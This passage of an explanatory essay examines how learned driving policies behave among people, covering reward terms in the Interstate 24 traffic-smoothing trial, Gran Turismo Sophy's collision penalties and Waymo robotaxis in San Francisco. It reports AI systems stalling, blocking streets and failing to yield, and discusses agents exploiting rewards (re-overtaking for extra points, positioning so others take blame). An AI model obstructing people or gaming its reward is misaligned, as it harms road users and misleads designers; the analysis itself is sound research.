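The first principle in the UK draft is that vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. It lists no exceptions, but the law already contains some. For example, British drivers may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle, such as a parked van, if the way is clear.

Cases are harder when the principles conflict. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind an automated car at a red light, and the car can make room only by edging over the stop line. Under the first principle the car should stay where it is, but under the eighth it should interact safely with emergency services. A rulebook would have to rank one above the other or treat the two as incomparable. The draft lists ten principles but does not rank them.

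The UN rules also require compliance with traffic law, and the EU's approval form includes the manufacturer's explanation of how it checked that the vehicle complies. China has presented a test method to the UN working party on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the method applies the same traffic rules to automated vehicles as to human drivers and checks compliance against 398 criteria. None of these measures gives developers a general test for when breaking a traffic law is justified. The UN's guidance on its rules, which was due for further discussion in September 2026, may provide more detail.

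Until regulators decide when a car may break a traffic rule, developers have to decide for themselves when they write a filter or rank the rules in a rulebook. A car that treats every rule as absolute will sometimes block the road, and one that may break rules to save time will need a threshold for how much time saved justifies doing so. An engineer can write that threshold down for a regulator to inspect. If the developer leaves it to the reward, the threshold will depend on the penalty, the discount factor and the traffic in the simulator, and nobody may know what it is until the car breaks a rule.

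## Trials with learned drivers among people

A trial among people tests how human drivers respond to a learned driver. If the researchers publish the reward, anyone can also compare the agent's driving with the behaviour the reward encourages. One trial put learned cruise controllers into rush-hour traffic in Tennessee, and an earlier one raced a learned driver against champion players of a video game.

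### Smoothing traffic on Interstate 24

On a busy motorway, one driver can brake slightly, the next a little harder, and so on until cars further back stop although nothing is blocking the road. A car can weaken this stop-and-go wave by leaving a gap ahead and driving at a steady speed instead of hurrying up to the next queue. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces its project to a 2016 ring-road experiment in Arizona that reduced such jams with partly automated driving.

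The project, called CIRCLES, then moved to a public road. According to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*, the trial ran from 14 to 18 November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The researchers put 100 specially equipped cars into morning rush-hour traffic on a stretch recorded by almost 300 cameras.

The controllers set the cars' speed but did not steer, and the cars did not communicate with each other. A central server sent each car a target speed based partly on commercial traffic data. These data were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes, so a car could not rely on them to locate a traffic wave. Each car also had to respond to the vehicle in front.

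*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team tried controllers based on mathematical models as well as some developed with AI, so the trial was not purely a test of reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues designed the system so that they could swap controllers from one day to the next, based on data less than 24 hours old.

The cars also differed. Lee and colleagues list Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. Only the RAV4s accepted direct commands to accelerate or brake, while the others accepted new settings for their built-in cruise control. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned controller for each method. Vanderbilt University mentions only Rogues, perhaps because they made up most of the fleet.

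### The reward and the gap limits

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the full reward for a version that controls acceleration directly:

$$r_t = -0.06\,\bar E_t - 0.02\,a_t^2 - 0.6\,[\text{gap outside limits}] - 0.005\,\frac{h_t}{v_t}$$

Here $\bar E_t$ is the average rate of energy use of the controlled car and the 24 simulated cars behind it, $a_t$ is the controlled car's acceleration, $h_t$ is the gap to the car ahead and $v_t$ is the controlled car's speed. The last term applies only when the gap is over 10 metres and the speed is over 1 m/s. The controlled car's own fuel counts for one twenty-fifth of the energy term, so the reward mostly encourages it to help the people behind.

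The first two terms alone would reward a car for stopping, or for staying so far back that it rarely has to brake, since both save fuel and avoid acceleration. The other two terms penalise this. The penalty on the gap itself is small. At 30 m/s, a car loses 0.02 points a step for lengthening the gap from two seconds to six, the same as for accelerating at 1 m/s². It loses 0.6 for leaving the permitted range.

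Lichtlé and colleagues also enforce the range of allowed gaps with rules outside the learned policy. The upper limit is 120 metres or six seconds, whichever is longer, and the car must accelerate at 1.5 m/s² if the gap exceeds it. The lower limit depends on both cars' speeds, and the car must brake at 3 m/s² if the gap falls below it.

For example, suppose the car ahead alternates between ten seconds at 20 m/s and ten seconds at 10 m/s. The learned car starts 50 metres behind and drives at a steady 15 m/s. The gap grows to 100 metres, then shrinks back to 50, just above the lower limit of 48 metres for those speeds. The car never has to brake, and neither does anyone following it at the same speed. If each phase lasted 20 seconds, holding that steady speed would require the gap to grow to 150 metres. The upper limit would make the car speed up at 120 metres, so it could absorb only part of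 the wave.

The reward has no term for a collision. In training, the lower limit prevents collisions and the reward penalises the policy for triggering it, much like the penalised filter in the previous section. The limit suits traffic waves better than emergencies. When both cars are at 30 m/s, it allows a gap of 30 metres. If the car ahead then braked to a stop at 8 m/s², a car braking at 3 m/s² would need a gap of 94 metres, even if it responded instantly. On real cars, Lichtlé and colleagues add a separate safety layer.

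Discounting gives this policy only a slight incentive to collect rewards sooner. The discount factor is 0.999 per action, and each action lasts one second in training, so a reward at the end of a 50-second drive keeps about 95% of its value.

### Drivers who cut in

Other drivers tend to move into a 100-metre gap in rush-hour traffic. Each car that does so takes some of the space the learned car was keeping for the next slowdown, so the learned car has to brake sooner or drop back again.

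Lichtlé and colleagues trained the policy in a single lane, where no car could cut in, and added lane changes only for testing. At each step, a formula calibrated on data from Interstate 24 gave the probability that a car would cut in, based on the gap size and the speed of the car ahead. The table shows the simulated improvement in miles per gallon for 200 cars, 8 of them controlled by the policy. In each test, the lead car replayed a different recording of a real car on Interstate 24.

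| Recording | Without lane changes | With lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 15.4% |

Lane changes halved the improvement on recording 5 and cut it by about a quarter on recording 6, both of which have strong waves. On the first two recordings, the savings increased with lane changes, although Lichtlé and colleagues say that lane changes reduce the savings, as one would expect. The same happened with 20 controlled cars.

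The percentages are also slightly higher than the actual fuel savings. Lichtlé and colleagues report that energy consumption fell by over 15% on recording 6 with lane changes, but their table shows a 15.4% increase in miles per gallon, which is equivalent to using 13.3% less fuel per mile.

Cutting in also has a benefit, because it restores some of the road capacity lost to the large gaps. On recording 6 with lane changes, traffic flow fell by only 5%. Lichtlé and colleagues found that a higher upper limit saved more fuel but usually reduced the flow further, so setting the limit means trading fuel savings against traffic flow.

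Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to take advantage of cars that always yield. Drivers who cut in front of a cautious learned car do something similar, but the consequences are milder because the car can keep moving and rebuild its gap. The lane-change formula does not account for how other drivers learn. They might cut in more often once they recognise a car that always leaves room, or come to resent it if they are stuck behind it.

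### From the simulator to the road

The fuel savings in the table are simulated, not measured on Interstate 24. They depend heavily on how the simulated drivers behave. Lichtlé and colleagues used IDM cars and chose settings that make waves grow whenever traffic is slower than 18 m/s. If real drivers amplify waves less than these cars do, a smoothing car can save less fuel.

A saving measured on the road is harder to interpret. Congestion varies from morning to morning regardless of the test cars, and five mornings provide little data to average. If the controllers also changed, an improvement could come from the new controller or from lighter traffic. The cameras record how the surrounding cars move, but analysts have to estimate their fuel use with a model. The share of controlled cars also matters. For 100 cars to make up 4% of the traffic, as in the table, there can be no more than 2,500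 vehicles in total.

The trial is better evidence that such policies can be transferred to real cars at all. Lichtlé and colleagues trained their policy in about six hours on 90 processors, using 50-second excerpts from only four recordings. Several choices probably made the transfer easier. Besides the traffic data, the policy needs only the speed and distance of the car ahead, which ordinary sensors can measure. In simulation it also worked without the server's target speeds, though the improvement on recording 6 fell from 20% to 17%. And because the simulated traffic follows a recording of a real car, the policy's car meets real traffic waves, although the drivers behind it are simulated.

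Other researchers have tried to prepare policies for the differences between simulation and reality. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which Jang and others transferred policies to a small-scale model of a road network without retraining. A policy trained with random noise added to its observations and actions cut travel time at a roundabout by 5% compared with one trained without noise. Chalaki and others later got better results by training the policy against an adversary instead of adding random noise.

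*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) focuses on differences between vehicles. Its learned car also has to smooth out traffic waves, but its mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip vary. A policy trained for one car could brake too late in a heavier one, which slows down less quickly. This kind of training doesn't address whether human drivers will respond as expected.

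The interaction on Interstate 24 was also simple. Other drivers could follow the learned car, overtake it or cut in, but they didn't have to work out whether it would give way. *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout* (2023) comes closer to testing that. It trained a policy for a roundabout, asked people to judge the smoothness and safety of the traffic in a simulator, and found that human-driven vehicles benefited from the learned driving. People in a simulator can say whether a merge feels rude, but they may take more risks than on a road because a crash can't hurt them.

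### Penalising collisions in Gran Turismo

Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing program from Sony AI, is an older example of a learned driver among people, and its reward had to encourage much more assertive driving. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained it to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. They first rewarded it for progress along the track and penalised it for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip. This was enough to make it faster than the best human players when it drove alone.

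Rewarding progress alone was not enough for racing, because the agent could collect plenty of reward by following a fast opponent instead of risking a crash to get past. Wurman and colleagues therefore also rewarded it for gaining ground on nearby cars and penalised it equally for losing ground. Without this penalty, the agent could have gained extra reward by letting a car pass and then overtaking it again.

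Collisions were harder to handle. In Gran Turismo, human stewards decide who deserves a penalty, and they tolerate some accidental contact. The agent received data from the game on whether two cars had touched, but not on who was to blame. Wurman and colleagues tried to write rules that assigned blame, but as these rules became more accurate, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

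The paper does not explain why, but the gap rule may be one reason. If the agent is blamed for only one collision in four, its average penalty per collision falls by three quarters, and the agent may accept up to four times the risk. It can also learn to put its car where the other driver will be blamed for any contact.

For the final races, Wurman and colleagues penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. They also penalised it for hitting a car from behind, in proportion to the square of the difference in speed, so a difference of 10 m/s brought 100 times the penalty of a difference of 1 m/s.

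On the fastest track, Sarthe, the agent still collided too often, but raising the penalty for all collisions made it very timid. Wurman and colleagues instead kept a penalty for any collision and added another for collisions that were probably the agent's fault. These included hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight, and any collision in a bend unless the other car had hit the agent from behind. When the researchers removed parts of the collision penalties, the agent became notably more aggressive.

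The agent's driving in the match depended on human selection as well as the reward. Wurman and colleagues saved thousands of policies during their experiments, filtered them by speed and collisions, and had a committee study the best ones. Test drivers then raced against the finalists, and their opinions influenced the choice. Knox and colleagues criticised this kind of trial-and-error design, but here people who had raced against the agent helped to judge the result.

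### Choosing opponents for training

The agent trained only against copies of itself, so it overfitted to that traffic and was badly prepared for people. A human might brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. An agent used to its own timing would then run into the back of the car and receive a penalty.

Wurman and colleagues trained their racing agent against a mixture of policies from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. The agent became too aggressive when it trained only against the built-in drivers, and less competitive when it trained against aggressive opponents.

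Some situations also came up too rarely for the agent to learn from. For example, one car can overtake another on a long straight by driving close behind it, where there is less air resistance, and then pulling out. This may happen only a few times in a race, and if the opponent always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. A retired competitive player helped the researchers choose such situations, and they started many training runs from variations of them. They also saved moments just before the agent lost control and had it practise from those points.

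At Sarthe, eight copies of the agent could get through the first tight bends fairly smoothly, but with human drivers the start was always chaotic, with a fair amount of bumping. For the second match, Wurman and colleagues used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres. Even so, the agent that started in front collided with a human driver, slid off the track and dropped to last place before recovering to win.

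### The two matches

Four copies of the agent raced four of the world's best players in July and October 2021. The human team won the first match by 86 points to 70, and the agents won the second by 104 to 52. Between the matches, Wurman and colleagues improved the training and the mixture of opponents, enlarged the network and made small changes to the inputs and rewards.

Because all of this changed at once, the two scores can't show which change mattered most. The separate tests with different opponents and collision penalties are better evidence about driving style, although in those tests the agent raced copies of itself rather than people.

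The second match also included bad driving. At Sarthe, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. The agents therefore achieved a high score without having fully learned the players' etiquette.

### Why racing differs from traffic

In racing, one driver gains by holding another back. Gran Turismo Sophy was rewarded for doing so, and it learned to block other cars. On the road, the same reward would encourage a car to obstruct people who are not competing with it. Drivers in a race also expect opponents to attack small gaps, and a mistake loses them a few seconds instead of causing an injury. Races have no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, and stewards review incidents immediately, whereas most rude driving on the road goes unpenalised.

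The agent also avoided the transfer problem that the cars on Interstate 24 faced, because it trained and competed in the same game. It had a precise map, knew the exact position and speed of nearby cars, and saw cars behind it as clearly as those in front. Only the human opponents were new. The chaotic starts are therefore fairly clear evidence that unfamiliar drivers can cause trouble even when the physics is the same as in training and the sensors are perfect.

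One referee in Nature's *Peer Review File* called the results impressive but doubted they were important or general enough for the journal. The doubt about generality is justified for driving on roads. The finding about blame is still relevant, since developers of road cars also have to decide whether to penalise every collision or only those their car causes.

The players learned from the agent. Before the first match, Valerio Gallo raced against a recording of it on the Maggiore track. His best lap took 114.466 seconds, compared with the agent's 114.249, and he later improved to 114.181. He might have improved anyway, but another player, Emily Jones, said that watching the agent had shown her where to brake earlier. If drivers on the road study learned cars as closely, a five-morning trial is too short to show how they will eventually treat those cars.

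## Robotaxis observed in dense city traffic

The trial on Interstate 24 gave drivers five mornings to get used to cars with learned controllers. In San Francisco, driverless taxis have carried paying passengers since 2022, so residents have had years to learn how the cars behave and adjust. But an outside observer there can't hold conditions fixed, because the companies regularly update the software while the fleet, routes and public's habits also change.

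### From hesitation to "confidently assertive"

The first complaints about robotaxis in San Francisco were that they got in the way. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, began selling driverless rides there in June 2022, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, wanted to follow with a much larger service. According to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), city officials told regulators that driverless cars had interfered with traffic and public transport, and asked that the cars perform better before the companies expanded. A few months later, Hackaday's *Why Do Self-Driving Cars Keep Causing Traffic Jams* (2023) called San Francisco "ground zero" for such traffic jams.

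The early cars were not always timid, though. Tech Brew's *In San Francisco, robotaxis navigate more than just steep streets* describes five Waymo rides its reporter took in June 2023. On one, the car made four left turns instead of a single right. During one of those turns, it crossed a lane where traffic had slowed for a pedestrian, and it was still turning when the traffic started moving again and drivers honked. Pedestrians and drivers mostly kept well away from the car, apparently unsure whether it would slow down. Millard-Ball had expected people to be wary at first.

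Late in 2024 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler reported in the Washington Post that Waymos often failed to stop when he stepped onto a marked crosswalk near his home (summarised in Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). He filmed more than a dozen cars failing to stop in one week (extract in Pixel Envy, *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*). The cars stopped in about 30% of his more than 20 attempts to cross, and he couldn't work out why they stopped some times and not others (video quoted in Slashdot, *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*). With so few attempts, the true stopping rate at that crosswalk could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

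In 2025 William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, took a San Francisco Chronicle reporter on a ride to show how the cars had changed. According to a summary by SFist, a local news site, the car was already rolling forward when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Riggs reported "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness" in general. He had been documenting the changes, but the summary gives no counts. He also has a favourable view of the technology. California Sun's *Professor William Riggs on why we fear Waymos more than bad drivers* (2026) reports his opinion that society holds self-driving cars to an impossible standard.

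A rolling start saves a few seconds each time. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes five seconds to cross two 3.5-metre lanes. If the pedestrian still has two lanes to cross after leaving the car's lane, a car that starts then moves off five seconds sooner than one that waits for the crosswalk to empty. This is safe as long as the pedestrian keeps walking, but someone who turns back to pick up a dropped phone would be walking towards a moving car.

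*Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), the best-known account, appeared in the Wall Street Journal that December and collected reports from residents. One man said that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. A driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel. At a four-way stop, another Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, had avoided them for trips downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now found that they got through the area at least as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed uncomfortably close to other cars.

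Waymo confirmed that the change was intentional. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", which he said was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that cars that are too passive become disruptive. David Margines, another product manager at Waymo, told the Chronicle that an assertive driver is also more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers.

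Ludwick's reasoning fits the gap rule, under which a car loses more by waiting in heavy traffic. Ludwick also counts the delay to everyone behind, which the simplest form of the rule leaves out. If ten cars are queuing behind a robotaxi, ten seconds of hesitation delays them by a total of 100 seconds.

Some of the behaviour in the Journal's report has little to do with assertive driving. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn, and another Waymo reportedly changed lanes without signalling. A story about a car rolling through a stop sign was second-hand, and Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely.

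The residents' accounts agree with the company's description of its aims, so the change is probably real, but they can't show how large it was. The fleet was growing at the same time, and a resident who passes twice as many Waymos will see twice as many bold manoeuvres even if each car drives as before. Some Waymos were also already failing to yield at Fowler's crosswalk in 2024, when the Journal's "polite" period was supposedly still under way.

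### What is public about Waymo's training

Waymo's researchers have published methods for training driving policies, but these are not necessarily the methods used to train its taxis. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for plain behaviour cloning to handle complex situations. They altered the recorded driving to create examples of collisions and of driving off the road, then trained a policy that was penalised for such events and encouraged to make progress, and this policy drove a real car.

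The most relevant paper came four years later. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their policy $\pi$ maximises the sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the expected return. The right-hand term is higher when the policy gives a high probability to the action $a$ that the human driver took in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Imitation guides the policy in situations similar to many in the recordings, while the reward matters more in unfamiliar ones.

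The reward itself covers only two dangers:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{vehicle}} - 1,\; 0) + \operatorname{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\; -2,\; 0)$$

Here $d_{\text{vehicle}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle. The car loses no points until it comes within a metre of that vehicle, and it loses 1 point per step if they touch. $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance in metres to the road edge, negative while the car is on the road. The `clip` function keeps the second term between −2 and 0, so the car loses no points if it stays at least a metre inside the edge, 1 point per step on the edge, and 2 points per step a metre or more beyond it.

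A stationary car with a metre of space around it gets the maximum reward, which is zero, so reinforcement learning alone produced slow driving. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the recordings. A failure means the car collided or left the road during a ten-second scene.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
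|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

With the safety reward added, the policy had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method in the hardest scenes. Across all scenes, it did no better than that method and covered less ground.

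Lu and colleagues then added a small reward for progress. The policy covered significantly more distance without a major loss of safety, but a large reward made it perform worse. Adding a small progress reward is thus a documented way to make a policy less hesitant without new data or looser rules, although distance covered is only a rough sign of assertiveness. There is no public evidence that Waymo used such a reward to change its taxis.

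The reward in the paper probably has little direct influence on how long a car waits at a junction, because the discount factor is 0.92 per step. If the policy acts 15 times a second, the sampling rate of the recordings, a penalty one second away counts for 29% of its value and a penalty three seconds away for about 2%. The policy would then learn whether to wait ten seconds for a gap mostly from the human drivers in the recordings.

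The test also provides little evidence about negotiation, because the other road users replayed their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combined method by cause. In 15 of them, another road user ran into the car because the car was not where the human driver had been in the recording. In one scene, the policy trained by reinforcement learning alone slowed down in a junction and a vehicle hit it from behind, though a real driver might have braked.

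Later statements are less specific. In *The Waymo Driver's Rapid Learning Curve* (2023), Waymo called machine learning the "backbone" of its driver and credited it with making the driving smooth and human-like. The company said it learns from events across the whole fleet and regularly releases new software to every car. It did not specify the reward, how heavily imitation was weighted, or the makeup of the simulated traffic.

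Bindley's report attributes the 2025 change of style to software updates, and SFist says that engineers had been testing various behaviours. None of the sources discussed here ties the change to a reward, to data or to rules, and both descriptions are compatible with all three. The table gives possible explanations of each kind for two of the behaviours people reported.

| Behaviour | Through the reward | Through the data | Through a rule |
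|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls forward before the crosswalk is empty | More reward for progress | More recordings of drivers who do this | A shorter required distance from the pedestrian |
| Crosses a double yellow line to pass a delivery truck | A smaller penalty for crossing | Recordings of drivers who pass trucks | A rule against blocking traffic, ranked above the one about the line |

Ludwick's own example was the truck. He told Bindley that road rules can conflict, since a driver should not cross the double line but should not obstruct traffic either. He was explaining why the behaviour is reasonable, which does not establish that the car uses a rulebook of ranked rules, because a policy that learned the behaviour by copying human drivers would act the same way.

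### What video studies show about hesitation

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, has studied the cars' overly cautious driving for years. With Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, he analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, mostly by enthusiasts riding in self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes their study, *The Halting Problem*. The researchers examined short sequences closely instead of counting events across the whole sample.

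In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no crosswalk. The car slows, and the two adults wave it on. It stops next to them anyway and waits for 11 seconds. When they start to cross, it moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. By the usual measures this car was cautious, since it yielded to people who had no marked crossing and had waved it on. It still frightened them, because its stop seemed to signal that they could cross, and it then moved off as they did.

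Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, explains such failures by treating movement as communication. In this account, road users combine basic elements such as gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping to make offers, accept them or show that they are in a hurry. A collision penalty gives a policy no training signal for this use of stopping unless a misunderstood stop leads to a crash in its simulator. Waymo's 2023 statement describes loudspeaker messages that can partially substitute for such signals by telling pedestrians they are in the car's planned path.

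Brown later filmed self-driving cars in the United States, and his colleague Hannah Pelikan filmed automated shuttle buses while riding them over a long period. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the cars have trouble at four-way intersections, where drivers go roughly in order of arrival. A car stops, waits a long time to decide, and sometimes starts at the same moment as another driver. When that happens, it stops again, and it is unclear who will go first.

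Slow reactions make these false starts more common. Suppose two drivers each set off at a random moment within the same four seconds, and each holds back if they notice that the other has moved. Both will set off about 14% of the time if noticing takes 0.3 seconds, and about 44% of the time if it takes one second. The numbers are invented, but they show how a car could have trouble even if it accepts the same gaps as a human driver. Pelikan also gives advice about timing, saying that the vehicle should accelerate quickly when people make room for it.

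These studies explain how hesitation causes trouble but can't show how often it does, because people are probably less likely to upload videos of uneventful rides, and the researchers then looked for moments when something went wrong. The 70 videos also predate the reported change in driving style, and the 2026 account does not compare the cars before and after that change.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement that would settle the matter, such as the accepted gaps or yield rates of robotaxis at the same junctions in 2024 and 2026. Someone could do this without the company's cooperation by repeating Fowler's test at his crosswalk, with more attempts and a count of human drivers as well. The human count matters because of the argument that Waymos need not stop where human drivers would not. Phil Koopman, who researches autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, responded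 to that argument by saying that a Waymo that stopped conspicuously might encourage other drivers to do the same, according to Slashdot.

Fowler's rate of three stops in ten is close to the 39% of scenes in which the Tartu policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian. That policy had no reward for stopping. Waymo's cars might also lack such a reward, or they might have one but predict that the pedestrian will wait, or they might have learned from drivers who don't stop.

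### Crash rates and the missing comparison

Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities and years, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent count by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

The researchers had to make crash data for automated and human-driven cars comparable, because companies must report even minor scrapes while human drivers often don't report them. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, which left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Of these, 89 involved a Waymo, and in 64 of those the car was driving without a person supervising it.

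Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that period, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. With only 64 Waymo crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, allowing for chance alone. That range leaves out the uncertainty in judging which crashes people would report. This judgement may even bias the comparison against Waymo, since people fail to report many crashes that they should.

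The result varies by city:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

Austin had relatively little data. San Francisco is the most relevant city for dense traffic, and the advantage there was about half the overall figure. The reduction in injuries was larger, at 81% across the four cities. The comparison also covers all human drivers, including bad ones. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, notes that many safety experts would rather compare robotaxis with professional drivers, or at least with people who are driving well, as the draft British standard does.

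None of this evidence tests the change in driving style. The crash records run from July 2021 to December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, and the reports of more assertive driving date from 2025. The 68% figure therefore applies to the supposedly polite cars and can't show that assertive driving is safe. Nor can it show that caution explains the low crash rate, since Waymo's cars also have no human driver who could be drunk or distracted by a phone.

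Margines told the Chronicle that driving more like humans had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data behind this. Waymo's public figures don't isolate the effect of the change. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than an average human driver would have had over the same distance, or 35 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 38. Three crashes are too few to compare safety before and after the change.

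Cumulative crash rates also respond slowly to recent changes, so a large decline in safety is easy to miss. If a fleet drives 100 million miles at 1.28 crashes per million, then another 20 million at a 50% higher rate, its cumulative rate rises to only 1.39, and its advantage over human drivers falls from 68% to 66%.

A separate count for each period would be better but would require a lot of driving. An analyst would need about 60 million miles before the change and as many after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 50% rise from 1.28. Detecting a 20% rise would take about 340 million miles in each period. Waymo had driven 100 million driverless miles in total by the time of Bindley's report. For now, an analyst could detect only a large effect on ordinary crashes, and would also have to allow for new cities and new kinds of road. Near misses are more common than crashes, so counting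 them would give an answer sooner, but the company would have to release the data.

### When caution blocks the street

These crash rates exclude cars that block a junction without hitting anything. The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting* describes a tendency to stop in the middle of the road at the first sign of a problem. In a 2023 statement, Waymo said that its cars may slow down or stop if they assess this as the safest course, and acknowledged a stall in heavy fog in San Francisco early that year. The company later reran the event with newer software and concluded that the car would have driven through.

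The largest early test came on 20 December 2025, less than three weeks after the Journal's report, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributed the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights.

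Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars got through 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power failure. In a statement reproduced by Stanford CIS, a law-school centre for internet policy, Waymo says that cars stalled because so many asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late.

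A queue of this kind grows quickly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. In an invented example, staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive eight, so nobody waits long. If a power cut raises requests to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes. A check that delays one car by a few seconds on an ordinary day can therefore stop a fleet when every car needs it at once. The Stanford analysis adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff released them also mattered.

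The power cut is the best-documented case of Waymo's caution, which the company attributes to a procedure outside the driving policy. The procedure works much like an imposed rule, so changing the reward for progress would not have moved a car that was waiting for permission. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then returned them to their depots in waves. It also announced an update to let them cross junctions affected by a power cut "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive.

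Waymo's cars still stalled after they became more decisive. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026), which draws on the New York Times, reports that as the crowd left, Waymos blocked intersections and held some drivers up for over three hours. At least two drove over exploding fireworks, which a person would have avoided, and one of these cars caught fire. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes such failures to new situations that the cars have no script to handle.

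KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* reports that the mayor wrote to the state a few weeks later to ask for new standards. Federal regulators were separately concerned about cars that obstruct emergency services.

Smaller stalls happen on ordinary days. Domonoske was waiting for a Waymo in Los Angeles when it stopped in the middle of an intersection and blocked a construction truck for about four minutes. The app told her the car needed to move to a new location, and she could not get in. In May 2026 a woman filmed herself stuck behind two Waymos at a traffic light. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that she sat through ten green lights in 50 minutes. That would mean five minutes between greens, which is unusually long, so she may not have counted them all.

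These cars can stall for many reasons besides being too cautious. A car may be waiting for a larger gap, for a remote worker or for a route to its pick-up point, or its software may have failed. Training it to accept smaller gaps would help only in the first case. A count of stalls per million miles, with causes, would show whether the assertive style reduced disruption, as Ludwick said it was meant to, but the public record mostly covers the worst days.

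### Other operators

Several companies drive in the same city, so comparing Waymo with its competitors would help to separate the effect of training from the effect of the streets. The data don't allow this yet. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but neither had published its mileage, so their crash rates can't be calculated.

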